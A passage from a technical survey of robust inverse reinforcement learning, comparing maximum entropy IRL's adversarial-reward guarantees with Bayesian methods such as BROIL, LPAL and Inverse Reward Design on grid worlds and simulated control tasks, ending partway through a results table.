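Log loss is the natural measure for some tasks. In data compression, it gives the length of the code for each outcome (here 1.16 bits per trip on average). In Kelly gambling, where a bettor reinvests all winnings, it determines how fast the bettor's money grows. For another loss, Grünwald and Dawid replace the usual entropy with one built from that loss, and the robust decision can change.

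Suppose the robot's wheels melt on the second red cell, for a loss of 100, and its owner can fit heatproof wheels for 10 per trip. The maximum entropy forecast gives the two-red route a probability of 8.2%, so the owner expects to lose 8.2 per trip with ordinary wheels and keeps them. But an average of 0.4 red cells per trip is consistent with a probability of up to 20%, at which ordinary wheels lose 20 per trip on average. An owner who wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss therefore fits the heatproof wheels. The entropy suited to this decision is the lowest expected loss the owner could achieve if they knew the true mix of routes. It is highest when the two-red route has a probability of at least 10%, so the 8.2% mix no longer maximises it.

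Grünwald and Dawid take no side on whether anyone should reason from worst cases. For someone who does, their theorem supports using maximum entropy IRL to predict behaviour, but it does not show that the method avoids disasters.

### An opponent who changes the reward

Eysenbach and Levine carried the game over from forecasts to rewards in 2019. The agent chooses a policy, and the opponent replaces the reward $r$ with an altered reward $r'$. For a single decision, the opponent must satisfy

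$$\sum_a e^{\,r(a)-r'(a)} \le 1$$

Write $q(a)$ for the term $e^{\,r(a)-r'(a)}$. Then $r'(a) = r(a) - \log q(a)$, and the agent's expected altered reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \sum_a \pi(a)\log q(a)$$

The last part, with its minus sign, is the log loss of a forecaster who predicts the agent's actions with $q$. It is lowest when $q = \pi$, where it equals the policy's entropy. Therefore

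$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) = \min_{r'}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r']$$

An agent that maximises reward plus entropy thus maximises its worst-case return over a set of altered rewards. Eysenbach and Levine call this the robust set, but it is called the "covered set" here. In longer problems, the same limit applies separately in every state.

The worst altered reward is $r(a) - \log\pi(a)$, which adds a bonus to each action, larger for rarer ones. For the maximum entropy policy, the bonuses make all actions equally good. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) connects this to equilibria in games, where a player who randomises must be indifferent between the options.

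### Which rewards the guarantee covers

Each term in the opponent's sum is positive, so no term can exceed 1, and every action's altered reward must be higher than its original reward. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge this in an appendix, where they call the covered rewards "easier" than the original.

The learner at the top right of the nine-cell grid has fitted weights of −1 for white and −2 for red, so the shortcut returns −3 and the detour −6. If we treat this as a single choice between two routes, the maximum entropy policy takes the shortcut 95.3% of the time. Its average fitted return is −3.14 and its entropy is 0.19, so the theorem guarantees −2.95 under every covered reward.

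| Possible true returns (shortcut, detour) | Opponent's sum | Policy's average return |
|---|---|---|
| −2.95, −2.95 | 1 | −2.95 |
| −2.31, −5.31 | 1 | −2.45 |
| −3, −6 (as fitted) | 2 | −3.14 |
| −4, −6 | 3.7 | −4.09 |
| −21, −6 | 66 million | −20.29 |

Only the first two rows satisfy the limit of 1. In the last row, the true penalty for red is 20, which a demonstration from the top left cannot rule out.

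The fitted reward itself is outside the covered set. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, conclude that the method is not robust for the reward it trains on. Brekelmans and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, and the difference turns out to be one of bookkeeping. They penalise the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which for a uniform reference equals the negative entropy plus a constant. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the opponent's limit becomes

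$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\,\beta(r(a)-r'(a))} \le 1$$

where $1/\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With two routes and $\beta = 1$, the sum in the table may now be as high as 2, so the fitted reward just qualifies. In exchange, the guaranteed return falls by log 2, to −3.64.

The same shift explains a second disagreement. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) found that giving entropy more weight shrinks the covered set, while Brekelmans and colleagues found that it enlarges the set. More weight on entropy raises the return guaranteed in the first version, so fewer rewards can meet it, but lowers the guaranteed return in the second, so more rewards can.

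### Hidden costs fall outside

Neither version covers a hidden penalty, where the true reward is lower than the fitted one for some action and no higher for any other. Every exponential in the second sum is then at least 1, and at least one exceeds 1, so with a uniform reference the sum exceeds the limit for every value of $\beta$. Either version can cover a drop in the shortcut's return only if the detour's return rises to compensate, and even then the drop can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69) when $\beta = 1$.

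Eysenbach and Levine's 2021 paper describes the covered rewards as "not too much smaller than the original reward function". That reading needs a looser limit, and the theorem there has one, with a positive allowance $\epsilon$. (The printed theorem leaves the guaranteed return unchanged, but working through the algebra lowers it by $\epsilon$.) With a large enough allowance, there is a guarantee for every reward:

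$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r'] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + H(\pi) - \log\sum_a e^{\,r(a)-r'(a)}$$

When the penalty for red is 20, the right-hand side is −2.95 − 18 = −20.95. The policy's average return is −20.29, so the inequality holds, but this is not reassuring because the detour would have returned −6.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves a more general result in which a penalty replaces the hard limit. For any concave objective, the optimal policy is also optimal for some worst-case reward, chosen by an opponent who wants to lower the best achievable return but incurs a penalty for each change. The objective determines the penalties. With an entropy bonus of strength 1, changing the shortcut from −3 to −21 lowers the best achievable return by 3, from −3 to −6, but incurs a penalty of about 33 million. The opponent would never make that change, so there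 is no benefit in choosing a policy that guards against it.

The deeper mismatch is that the demonstrations do not shape the covered set. Brekelmans and colleagues suggest that an agent could use the penalty on its policy to express uncertainty about its reward estimate, and they name IRL as an application. But once the reward and the entropy weight are fixed, the covered set is the same whether the reward weights were learned from ten trips or ten thousand. A uniform reference also allows the same changes to the reward for an action the demonstrator took daily as for one that nobody has seen. To express real uncertainty, someone would have to work out which rewards are consistent with the data and choose the penalty accordingly.

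Randomising also raises the guaranteed return over the covered set only slightly. Under the first version of the theorem, a policy that always took the shortcut would have a guaranteed return of −3, compared with −2.95 for the maximum entropy policy. In general, the advantage over the best deterministic policy is at most $\log n$ for a choice between $n$ actions.

A designer can increase the hedge by weighting entropy more heavily. At ten times the weight, the learner takes the shortcut 57% of the time. Its average return improves from −20.3 to −14.6 if red carries a penalty of 20, but worsens from −3.1 to −4.3 under the fitted reward. Always taking the detour would return −6 in both cases. If the designer changes the entropy weight after fitting the reward, the policy will generally stop matching the demonstrator's feature counts, and the equal-return guarantee will then no longer hold.

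### What the reward experiments test

Eysenbach and Levine (2021) tested reward robustness directly on four simulated control tasks, scoring each policy on its worst covered reward, $r - \log\pi$. Standard training and maximum entropy training both earned high ordinary returns, but only maximum entropy training did well on the worst covered reward. This is unsurprising, because the average of $r - \log\pi$ is the policy's reward plus its entropy, which is what maximum entropy training maximises. The test therefore confirms that the algorithm optimises its objective. Showing that the objective protects against mistakes in the reward would require testing on rewards chosen in some other way.

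Husain and colleagues chose the rewards differently. They trained a controller to balance a simulated pendulum, using a reward that they had raised by about 5 wherever the true reward was −5 or lower, and then tested it on the true reward. Some entropy in training improved the result, but too much made it worse. A simulated running robot showed the same pattern. These tests are closer to the case of a hidden penalty, because the true reward was lower than the training reward in poor states and the same elsewhere. That difference puts the true reward outside the set that the guarantee covers, so the guarantee can't explain the improvement. Entropy also makes an agent explore more during training, which may be why the result improved.

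### Where the protection is real

Random behaviour does help an agent that can fail without harm and try again. In an example from Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 paper, a cookie is in one of two jars, and the agent keeps opening jars, without remembering earlier attempts, until it finds it. Suppose the left jar has the cookie with probability 0.9. An agent that always opens the left jar will never find the cookie one time in ten. The agent needs the fewest attempts on average if it chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of the probability that the cookie is there. It then opens the left jar 75% of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. This is the maximum entropy policy when the reward for opening a jar is half the log of that jar's probability. The result assumes that a wrong choice only adds one more attempt, so it doesn't apply to a robot whose wheels melt when it chooses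 wrongly.

Changes that block one route are similar. In the 2021 paper, a simulated robot trained with an entropy bonus learned to push a puck to its goal along many routes. When the experimenters added an obstacle, the robot often got past it, while a robot with standard training almost always hit it. The entropy bonus is useful here because some routes happen to miss the obstacle and a collision on the others is tolerable. (The paper's theorem about changed dynamics requires more than an entropy bonus. The designer has to train on a pessimistic reward that includes the logarithm of the intended one.)

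Changing the reference policy gives a stronger kind of protection. If $\pi_0$ gives an action zero probability, that action drops out of the opponent's sum, and the opponent can lower its reward without limit. The agent is safe because the penalty for ever taking the action is infinite. Husain and colleagues find the same effect in imitation learning when the objective is to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrator's visits to states and actions. The opponent can then make the reward as low as it likes wherever the demonstrator never went. On the three routes, such a learner would never take the two-red route. But the protection depends on staying where the demonstrator has been, and a learner at the top right of the grid has already left. Every route from there has an infinite penalty, so the objective doesn't distinguish between them.

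The remaining option is to start with the dangerous rewards. Given a list of candidates, Eysenbach and Levine search for a substitute reward whose covered set contains them all, then compute the maximum entropy policy for the substitute. They tested this on ten problems, each with five actions and five random candidate rewards. On average, the policy achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case return. Choosing actions uniformly at random achieved 60%, and a planner that gave each action its lowest listed reward achieved 56%. They also prove that a perfect substitute always exists, but their construction takes the logarithm of the robust policy, so it requires already knowing that policy.

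When the two candidate rewards for (shortcut, detour) are (−3, −6) and (−21, −6), the search lowers the shortcut's substitute reward without limit, and the policy takes the detour. Worst-case apprenticeship learning finds such policies more directly, by maximising the lowest return over a set of rewards. With either method, the designer has to include the candidate that gives the shortcut −21.

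## Small constructed worlds with ambiguous demonstrations

A cautious planner needs a list of candidate rewards that includes the dangerous ones. Bayesian IRL produces such a list from the demonstrations and assigns each candidate a probability. Brown and colleagues used Bayesian IRL to compare maximum entropy IRL with more cautious methods on a small grid, and they described maximum entropy IRL as "completely risk-neutral" based on this experiment.

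### Candidate rewards from one demonstration

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior distribution over reward functions and update it with Bayes' rule. The posterior probability of a reward function $r$ is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the demonstrations $D$ under it:

$$P(D|r) = \prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_r(s,b)}}$$

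Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaving optimally under $r$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta = 0$ the demonstrator chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, mistakes become rarer. This is the action-by-action model that suffers from label bias, so Bayesian IRL and the path form can yield different inferences from the same demonstration.

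The posterior has no known closed form, so a computer samples from it. The sampler takes a small random step from the current reward function to a new one, then accepts or rejects the step based on their posterior probabilities. Over many steps, it visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. Each step requires the optimal policy for the new reward function. Ramachandran and Amir save time by keeping the previous optimal policy and updating it only when the new reward function makes another action better.

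They then use only the mean of the posterior. They prove that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected gap between its return and the best achievable return. They prefer the mean to the most probable reward because a posterior in IRL typically has several peaks, and the highest may not be representative.

### A linear program for the average and the tail

Brown and colleagues keep all the samples. Their method, Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL), looks for the policy that maximises

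$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi,R)] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi,R)]$$

where $R$ is the uncertain reward function, $\psi$ is a score for the policy under that reward, and $\lambda$ is the designer's choice between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ only the average counts, which gives the optimal policy for the mean reward. At $\lambda = 0$ only the tail counts.

A change of variables turns this into a linear program. Let $u(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A set of non-negative numbers $u$ belongs to some policy exactly when the visits to every state balance:

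$$\sum_a u(s,a) = p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'}T(s|s',a')\,u(s',a')$$

The left side counts visits to the state, and the right side is the probability of starting there, $p_0(s)$, plus the discounted arrivals. The expected return under a candidate reward $R_i$ is the sum of $R_i(s,a)\,u(s,a)$ over all states and actions, which is linear in $u$.

The formula for CVaR contains the term $\max(0, \sigma - \psi_i)$, which isn't linear. The program therefore gives each candidate an extra variable $z_i$ and requires $z_i \ge 0$ and $z_i \ge \sigma - \psi_i$. A larger $z_i$ only lowers the objective, so when the tail has any weight, each $z_i$ that matters settles at the maximum it stands for. With $N$ equally likely candidates, the objective becomes

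$$\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_i\psi_i + (1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)N}\sum_i z_i\Big)$$

Dividing each $u(s,a)$ by the total visits to $s$ gives the action probabilities. Brown and colleagues solved a grid with 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop. The program needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities. For problems that have neither, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) uses gradient steps instead.

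The score $\psi$ can be the policy's expected return (here called the absolute measure) or that return minus the demonstrator's expected return (the relative measure). Both measures average over chance in the environment before BROIL applies CVaR, so BROIL guards against reward risk but is risk-neutral about outcome risk.

### The red and white grid

The test grid has red cells, white cells and an exit at the bottom right. Moves are deterministic and the discount factor is 0.95. The learner sees one demonstration, which reaches the exit through white cells only. It suggests that white is better than red and that reaching the exit is worthwhile, but it contains no actions from the states at the top right, where the shortest path to the exit crosses red.

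Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior with $\beta = 10$ and set the CVaR level at 0.95, so the tail is the worst 100 samples. They gave every weight vector length 1 because rescaling a reward doesn't change its optimal policy. Besides maximum entropy IRL, they tested a worst-case method, linear programming apprenticeship learning (LPAL), which Syed, Bowling and Schapire introduced in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008).

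| Method | Policy on the grid |
|---|---|
| Maximum entropy IRL | Highly random. Sometimes cuts through red, sometimes moves away from the exit |
| LPAL | Avoids red, but is highly random and sometimes slow to leave |
| BROIL, absolute measure, $\lambda = 0$ | Takes a shortcut through the red cell at the far right |
| BROIL, relative measure, $\lambda = 0$ | Avoids red completely |
| BROIL, relative measure, larger $\lambda$ | Increasingly willing to take the shortcut |
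| BROIL, $\lambda = 1$ | Takes a shortcut through red |

Brown and colleagues then computed each policy's return under all 2,000 samples and sorted the results. Both cautious BROIL policies did much better than maximum entropy IRL and LPAL. The policy for the absolute measure had the least difference between good and bad cases. The policy for the relative measure followed the demonstrator's returns more closely and had the better tail once those returns were subtracted.

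### Why the cautious policy can cross red

The learner goes through red under the most cautious setting of the absolute measure, which seems odd. The nine-cell grid shows how this happens. A learner that starts at the top centre can take either a shortcut over two white cells and one red one or a detour over five white cells. The demonstrator started at the top left and crossed four white cells.

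Weights of length 1 have the form $(-\cos\theta, -\sin\theta)$ for white and red. The demonstration is optimal for every angle from 45°, where white and red are equally bad, to 90°, where white has weight 0 and red has weight −1. If all these angles are equally plausible and there is no discounting, the two routes score as follows.

| | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | −1.65 | −1.86 |
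| CVaR at 0.95, absolute measure | −2.11 | −3.47 |
| CVaR at 0.95, relative measure | −0.96 | −0.69 |

When routes are judged by absolute return, the worst candidate reward functions for both routes penalize white and red by about 0.7 each, so the route with fewer cells scores better. Brown and colleagues give the same explanation for their grid. Subtracting the demonstrator's return cancels most of the penalty for white. The worst candidates for the shortcut then give white almost no penalty and red a penalty of 1, so the detour looks safer.

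Under the relative measure, a learner that must choose one route switches to the shortcut once the average gets more than 55% of the weight. A learner that can randomise can achieve a higher CVaR than either route gives alone. Taking the shortcut 30% of the time raises it to about −0.32, because neither kind of bad candidate then does much harm.

These results depend heavily on the convention that weights have length 1. CVaR compares returns across different rewards, so it depends on how those rewards are scaled. Suppose the designer instead fixes white at −1 and keeps the same angles. In the worst 5% of cases, red's reward is then below −25, and the shortcut's CVaR falls below −27. The detour always returns −5, so it is now also best under the absolute measure.

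The convention also thins the tail of the posterior. A reward with red 20 times as bad as white becomes roughly (−0.05, −1) after rescaling. The penalty for white is then so small that a demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ would have little reason to hurry. On the nine-cell grid, the direct walk to the exit has a likelihood of only 4% under this reward, compared with 91% when red is 1.7 times as bad as white. If white stayed at −1 and $\beta$ at 10, the likelihood would be above 99% for a red weight of either −2 or −20. Nearly all of the evidence against a disastrous red therefore comes from the rescaling rather than the demonstration, so a designer who worries about disasters should set the scale deliberately.

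### How LPAL came to loiter

LPAL plays against an opponent who picks the reward weights. In the version by Syed and colleagues, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer has to know in advance whether each feature is good or bad. The policy maximises its smallest advantage over the demonstrator:

$$\max_\pi\min_i\big(V_i(\pi) - V_i(\pi_E)\big)$$

where $V_i$ is the expected return when feature $i$ alone provides the reward. If the learner starts where the demonstrator did, this value can't be negative, because copying the demonstrator gives zero.

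Knowing the signs of the reward weights lets the learner outperform a poor demonstrator. Syed and colleagues tested this in a driving simulation with rewards for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Each of the three demonstrators was optimal at one of these and mediocre at the other two. With randomly drawn weights, the demonstrators averaged 8.25, 6.32 and 7.49, and the LPAL policies learned from them averaged 8.84, 7.26 and 8.12. An older, slower algorithm with the same theoretical guarantee did better, averaging 9.83, 8.76 and 9.74.

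Brown and colleagues removed the assumption about signs, since BROIL doesn't have that knowledge either. The opponent may then choose weights of either sign, as long as their absolute values sum to at most 1, and can punish any departure from the demonstrator in either direction. The best policy is the one that minimises the largest gap in feature counts,

$$\max_i|\mu_i(\pi) - \mu_{E,i}|$$

which makes LPAL a pure matching method that can never beat the demonstrator in its own worst case. On the nine-cell grid, a learner that starts one white cell from the exit would spend three extra steps on white to reach the demonstrator's count of four. This kind of matching accounts for the slow exits.

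The original version would have neither forced the learner to loiter nor discouraged it from doing so. If both features are known costs, any white count up to four gives a smallest advantage of zero, because the red count is already zero and can't go lower. Syed and colleagues concede that LPAL handles such ties badly.

LPAL's poor performance is therefore weak evidence against worst-case planning in general. As Brown and colleagues point out, the opponent in LPAL can choose a reward that contradicts the demonstration. Another worst-case planner could restrict the opponent to rewards that fit the demonstration.

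### Whether maximum entropy IRL is the risk-neutral end

The risk-neutral policy on this grid is BROIL at $\lambda = 1$, which takes the shortcut. Maximum entropy IRL had both a lower average and a worse tail than the BROIL policies, so it lies inside the trade-off frontier rather than at its risk-neutral end.

The most likely reason is its randomness. A step away from the exit lowers the return under almost every candidate reward that penalises white, so wandering lowers both the average and the tail. The BROIL policy at $\lambda = 1$ ignores risk entirely but still avoids this loss because it maximises expected return. An ordinary planner using the weights from maximum entropy IRL would also have avoided wandering, but Brown and colleagues did not test one, so their experiment can't separate the effect of ignoring risk from the effect of acting at random.

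The settings also make it unclear whether this learner matched the demonstrator at all. No finite weights can match the demonstration's feature counts exactly, because the demonstration never touches red. Brown and colleagues kept the weights at length 1 and made a path's probability proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the path's return and $\beta = 10$. This is equivalent to the usual path distribution with weights of length 10.

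On the nine-cell grid, the most likely weights of that length are roughly −4.6 for white and −8.9 for red. A learner with these weights follows the demonstrated path about 90% of the time and crosses about 0.04 red cells per trip, while the demonstrator crosses none. The weights make red about 1.9 times as bad as white, and a planner using them would take the shortcut from the top right, as the mean-reward policy did in the experiment.

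So the bound on the weights would not by itself make the learner wander much on a floor this small. The larger grid has many more paths, which makes wandering more likely. The fit may also have put most of the weight vector's allowed length on red and left almost no penalty on white. Another possible cause is the forward pass from the 2008 paper, which Snoswell and colleagues later found to be inexact. Running the same grid with the corrected passes and several values of $\beta$ would show how much of the result comes from the method rather than its settings.

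### When the posterior is also the judge

Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beats LPAL and maximum entropy IRL on both average return and robustness. However, they scored the policies on the same 2,000 samples that BROIL's linear program uses to find the best possible trade-off between those two scores, so any other policy could at most tie. Only the size of the gap between BROIL and the other methods is therefore informative.

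The samples also come from a model of the demonstrator in which actions depend on $Q^*$. Maximum entropy IRL assumes a different model, so the comparison evaluates it against a posterior that does not follow from its assumptions.

On an ambiguous grid, picking one true reward would decide the result in advance. Scoring on the posterior avoids this, as does drawing many true rewards at random. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took the second approach on 100 grids of 8 by 8 cells, each with its own random rewards and five demonstrations of five steps. They drew 5,000 samples from each posterior with an accurate but slow method, then computed one policy for the mean reward and another for the CVaR over the worst 10% of samples. In the table, 0 is the return of a random policy and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward.

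| Policy | True reward | Average over posterior | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the mean reward | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Best for CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Best for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| Random | 0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

The policy that is best under the true reward has a mediocre average score under the posterior and a terrible score in its tail. The demonstrations cover at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the best policy moves freely through cells whose rewards the learner can't infer. A posterior score measures how well a policy uses the available information, so it can rank the best policy below a worse one.

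The two learned policies did equally well under the true reward. Optimising CVaR improved the tail by 2.2 points, which is less than either figure's standard error. Caution made little difference in these grids, perhaps because the rewards were Gaussian and disasters were rare.

Caution had a larger effect when the posterior was poor. Bajgar and colleagues also ran AVRIL, an older and faster approximate method whose 90% intervals contained the true reward only 52% of the time. Its mean-reward policy scored −22.2 under the true reward, worse than acting at random, and its CVaR policy scored 36.7. With their own approximation, whose intervals were accurate, the CVaR policy scored slightly lower than the mean-reward policy, 66.9 to 70.8. Two approximations aren't enough to establish a rule. The comparison did not include maximum entropy IRL, so these grids provide no direct evidence of how it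 would rank.

### A machine with no demonstrator

The ageing factory machine problem shows the trade-off without demonstrations to interpret. Maximum entropy IRL can't be applied to it because there are no feature counts to match.

The policy with the best average never replaces parts, while the policy with the best CVaR at level 0.99 does, because the two costs have differently shaped distributions. Brown and colleagues give the cost of replacement a normal distribution, which has thin tails, and the cost of doing nothing a gamma distribution, which can combine a low mean with a long tail. For example, suppose replacement costs 20 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the cost of doing nothing has an exponential distribution (the simplest gamma) with a mean of 10. Doing nothing is then cheaper on average, but its worst 1% of cases average 56, compared with 22.7 for replacement.

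Brown and colleagues wrote these distributions by hand, so the problem shows that the program works as intended, but not how often real learned posteriors have tails like this.

### Lava and the worst case

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) go further than CVaR in *Inverse Reward Design* by planning for the worst sampled reward. Their evidence about the reward is a reward function that a designer wrote by hand and tested in a training environment with grass and dirt. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never considered.

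The robot treats the written reward $\tilde w$ as a clue to the true one, $w^*$. It assumes that the designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

$$P(\tilde w|w^*) \propto e^{\,\beta\, w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

The vector $\tilde\phi$ holds the feature counts that the robot gets when it follows $\tilde w$ in training. Training contains no lava, so the lava count is zero and every lava weight explains the written reward equally well. The posterior over the lava weight is therefore as wide as the prior.

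One of the two ways in which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute this posterior borrows the partition function of maximum entropy IRL:

$$\hat P(w|\tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\,\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)^\beta}\,P(w)$$

This is the posterior of a learner that has seen $\beta$ demonstrations with feature counts $\tilde\phi$ and assumes the path form. Maximum entropy IRL would leave the lava weight at its initial value. The demonstrator model is the same in both cases. The robot avoids lava because it keeps the whole posterior and plans cautiously.

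The experiments used grids called Lavaland, with 70% dirt and 30% grass in the training grids and 5% lava in the test grids. In the easy versions, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In the hard versions, it received only 50 noisy measurements per cell, and the designer had fitted the reward to samples of the familiar terrains. The robot that followed the written reward exactly entered lava more often than the robot that planned for the worst case. Worst-case planning helped most clearly when the reward depended directly on the raw measurements. Every method found the task much harder when the reward depended on the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

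The score was the share of runs that touched lava. A robot that never left its starting cell would have scored perfectly, so the test could not reveal whether the robot was too cautious.

A planner that prepares for the worst case must also choose between using the single candidate that is worst for the whole path and using the worst candidate at each step, which can give different answers. Suppose one candidate gives red −1 and blue −20, and another gives red −20 and blue −1. A path with one cell of each color totals −21 under either candidate, but taking the worst at each step gives −40, a total that neither candidate produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless found the step-by-step version more reliable. They suspect this is because a limited sample seldom contains one candidate that is bad for every dangerous terrain.

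The planner also needs a reference point. Suppose a shortcut returns −3 under one candidate reward and −21 under another, while a detour returns −6 under both. Measured against the detour, the shortcut scores +3 or −15. Its worst case is below the detour's score of 0, so the planner takes the detour. Measured against the shortcut, the detour scores −3 or +15. Its worst case is now below the shortcut's score of 0, so the planner takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several reference points and got the best results from the feature counts of the training environment. That choice resembles BROIL's relative measure, where the safe default is to behave as the demonstrator did.

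### The charge of overcaution

The argument for planning around the worst case is that it doesn't require trustworthy probabilities. A posterior depends on a prior, a model of the demonstrator and a convention about scale. In the red and white grid, the scale convention alone could reverse the choice. If a mistake is irreversible, a designer may reasonably refuse to rely on any of the three. *Learning safe policies with expert guidance* (2018) adopts a version of this approach in which an opponent chooses the rewards, but only from those consistent with the agent's knowledge, including the demonstrations. The paper describes the trained agent as avoiding potentially harmful states and imitating the expert elsewhere.

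In practice, though, the worst case is often the worst of a sample, so it depends on the sample size. A reward function with a posterior probability of 1 in 2,000 appears among 20 samples about 1% of the time and among 2,000 samples about 63% of the time. Probabilities therefore still affect the plan, even though the designer hasn't chosen how much risk to accept.

The main complaint is that such a planner gives up too much reward to avoid risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot, which avoids lava, would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Brown and colleagues object to a robot that refuses to cross any new patch of red flooring because it might be lava, and they also mention a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

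Replacing the worst case with CVaR doesn't fully answer this. Suppose an optional blue cell is worth +20 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. The worst case and the CVaR at level 0.95 are both −20, since the worst 5% of cases all lose 20. Both planners therefore skip the cell and forgo an average gain of 16. With BROIL's blend of the average and the CVaR, the robot enters the cell once the average gets more than 56% of the weight, and the designer has to decide whether a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 is acceptable.

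Asking someone avoids the dilemma. If the robot can find out what blue is worth before it moves, it gains 18 on average and never loses anything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to be the key to using the posterior well, and later work developed several kinds:

- Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, have the robot ask the designer to compare reward functions, and choose the comparisons that should be most informative. They report substantially better results in test environments than the original method.
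- *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the system propose new environments to the designer, choosing the one that should most reduce the entropy of the posterior.
- *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with risk-averse planning.

Someone has to be available to answer questions, and a car that meets an unfamiliar object at speed can't wait. The questions also have to address whatever is uncertain. If the designer compares two reward functions in an environment without lava, the answer leaves the lava weight just as uncertain as before.

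## Simulated control tasks and language models

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* extends BROIL from small grids to simulated robots by replacing the linear program with trial and error in a simulator. The resulting method, PG-BROIL, still maximises a blend of average return and CVaR over candidate rewards.

After each batch of runs, a computer scores the same runs under every candidate reward. This takes more computation but no additional runs. It then adjusts the policy to raise a weighted sum of the returns. The weight on candidate $r_i$ is

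$$P(r_i)\Big(\lambda + \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbf{1}[G_i \le \sigma^*]\Big)$$

where $G_i$ is the policy's expected return under $r_i$, $\sigma^*$ is roughly the value at risk, and the last factor is 1 for candidates in the tail and 0 for the rest. With 20 equally likely candidates, $\alpha = 0.95$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the worst candidate gets six times the weight of any other. As the policy improves, a different candidate may become the worst.

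### Trading average return for a better tail

Three of the test tasks start from a hand-written distribution over rewards, so they test the optimiser without demonstrations. In CartPole, a cart balances a pole and receives a reward of $b$ times its position on a track, where $b$ is one of seven values from −1 to 0.2. One unit left of centre, the cart earns 0.4 per step on average but loses 0.2 per step if $b$ is 0.2, whereas at the centre it earns 0 for every value of $b$.

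In the second task, a point-like robot can reach its goal through a grey region or around it. Each step in the region has an uncertain value:

| Value of a step in grey | −500 | −40 | 0 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The region's average reward is +5, but the experimenters set the CVaR level at 0.96, so the tail contains only the −500. (The printed reward formula has the opposite sign, which would make the region's average reward negative.) With a high $\lambda$ the robot drove straight through the region, and with a low $\lambda$ it took a longer path that avoided almost all of it.

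In both tasks, lowering $\lambda$ generally raised the CVaR and reduced the average return, as on the small grids. The experimenters plotted these results but didn't tabulate them. But at $\lambda = 0$ the navigation policy was worse on both measures than at $\lambda = 0.2$, because training on the tail alone was unstable. In a third task, a robot arm entered a risky region less often as $\lambda$ fell. When $\alpha$ was 0.8 or below, changing $\lambda$ had little or no effect on behaviour.

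The experimenters also replaced CVaR with the entropic risk measure, $-\frac{1}{k}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{-kX}]$, and got similar results. This measure is cautious because it reverses the signs in the path form's value for a chance event, $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{X}]$. A gamble that pays +5 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9 has an average payoff of −4. Its value is +2.70 under the path form and −4.89 under the entropic risk measure with $k = 1$.

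### Learning from ranked demonstrations

The remaining tasks use a posterior inferred from preferences. A person or a program ranks pairs of demonstrated runs, and a method called Bayesian REX samples reward weights, favouring those that give the preferred run in each pair a higher score. Scoring two fixed runs requires no planning, so this takes much less computation than Bayesian IRL, which needs an optimal policy for every sample.

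The sampler takes 20,000 steps and keeps 20 reward functions. At $\alpha = 0.95$, the tail contains only the worst of the 20, so PG-BROIL blends the average with the worst sampled case. This makes it sensitive to the number of samples, like other planners that optimize for the worst case.

In TrashBot, a robot should collect pieces of trash in a white area and stay out of the grey border. It learns from three ranked pairs of demonstrations, with features for being in white, being in grey and picking up trash. In the Reacher task, five ranked pairs show an arm moving to a target, but no demonstration enters one region of the table. During training and testing, that region sometimes lies between the arm and the target.

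The comparison includes behaviour cloning, a planner for the most likely reward and a planner for the posterior mean. It leaves out maximum entropy IRL itself but includes generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a descendant that uses neural networks, and RAIL, a variant of GAIL that penalises bad runs.

| Method | TrashBot: trash collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps at target | Reacher: steps in unknown region |
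|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 39.9 | 11.3 |
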